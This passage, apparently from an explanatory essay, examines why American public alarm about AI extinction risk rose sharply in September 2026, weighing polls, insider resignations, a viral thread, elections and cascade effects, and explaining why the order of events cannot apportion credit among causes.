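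People had other grievances. In March, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In a Bentley-Gallup poll reported by Semafor, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year. Most people came to oppose data centres in February and March, and by September 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. Lichtenberg points out that Hinton's warning had no such backlash to draw on when he left Google in 2023.

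The dates don't fit this explanation well. Sharma resigned in February, just as opinion on data centres was turning, and reached a tiny fraction of Coxon's audience. The incidents became public in July, but the surge in attention came in September. Fear for jobs was already high in March, and the answers about harm in daily life hardly changed afterwards.

The elections explain at most part of the alarm. Neither Cruz nor Sanders was up for re-election in 2026. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which concerns extinction. The November vote came too late to cause the September alarm, but the campaign may have made politicians quicker to comment on it.

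Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. In a related process, the information cascade, people have sensible reasons to copy one another. Suppose two people publicly say that a danger is real, and a third privately leans the other way on evidence about as good as theirs. Two opinions outweigh one, so the third agrees. The fourth sees three people in agreement and joins them, although the third added no evidence. Even after a hundred people have agreed in this way, their agreement rests only on what the first two knew. A cascade can start because an early post happened to get noticed, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

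### What the order of events can establish

A figure of about 10 per cent wasn't enough to cause the alarm by itself, since Hinton had already given one without that effect. An insider's resignation in February wasn't enough either, and the incidents didn't produce a reaction on this scale in July.

It can't divide the credit among the remaining causes. Suppose that without the summer's incidents Coxon's thread would have had 1 million views, like Sharma's, and that without the thread the incidents would have caused no wave at all. Together they produced 169 million views. The thread added all 169 million if we take the incidents as given, but if we start with the thread, the incidents added 168 million. Both calculations are correct, so we can't say which cause was really responsible.

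Pollsters could have separated the effect of September from that of the summer by asking Americans the same question about extinction in the last week of August and again in mid-September. No such pair of polls is known. Even such a pair wouldn't isolate the effect of hedging, because the whole country heard Hubinger say "more than 10 per cent", and there is no comparable country where people heard him say "almost certainly" instead.
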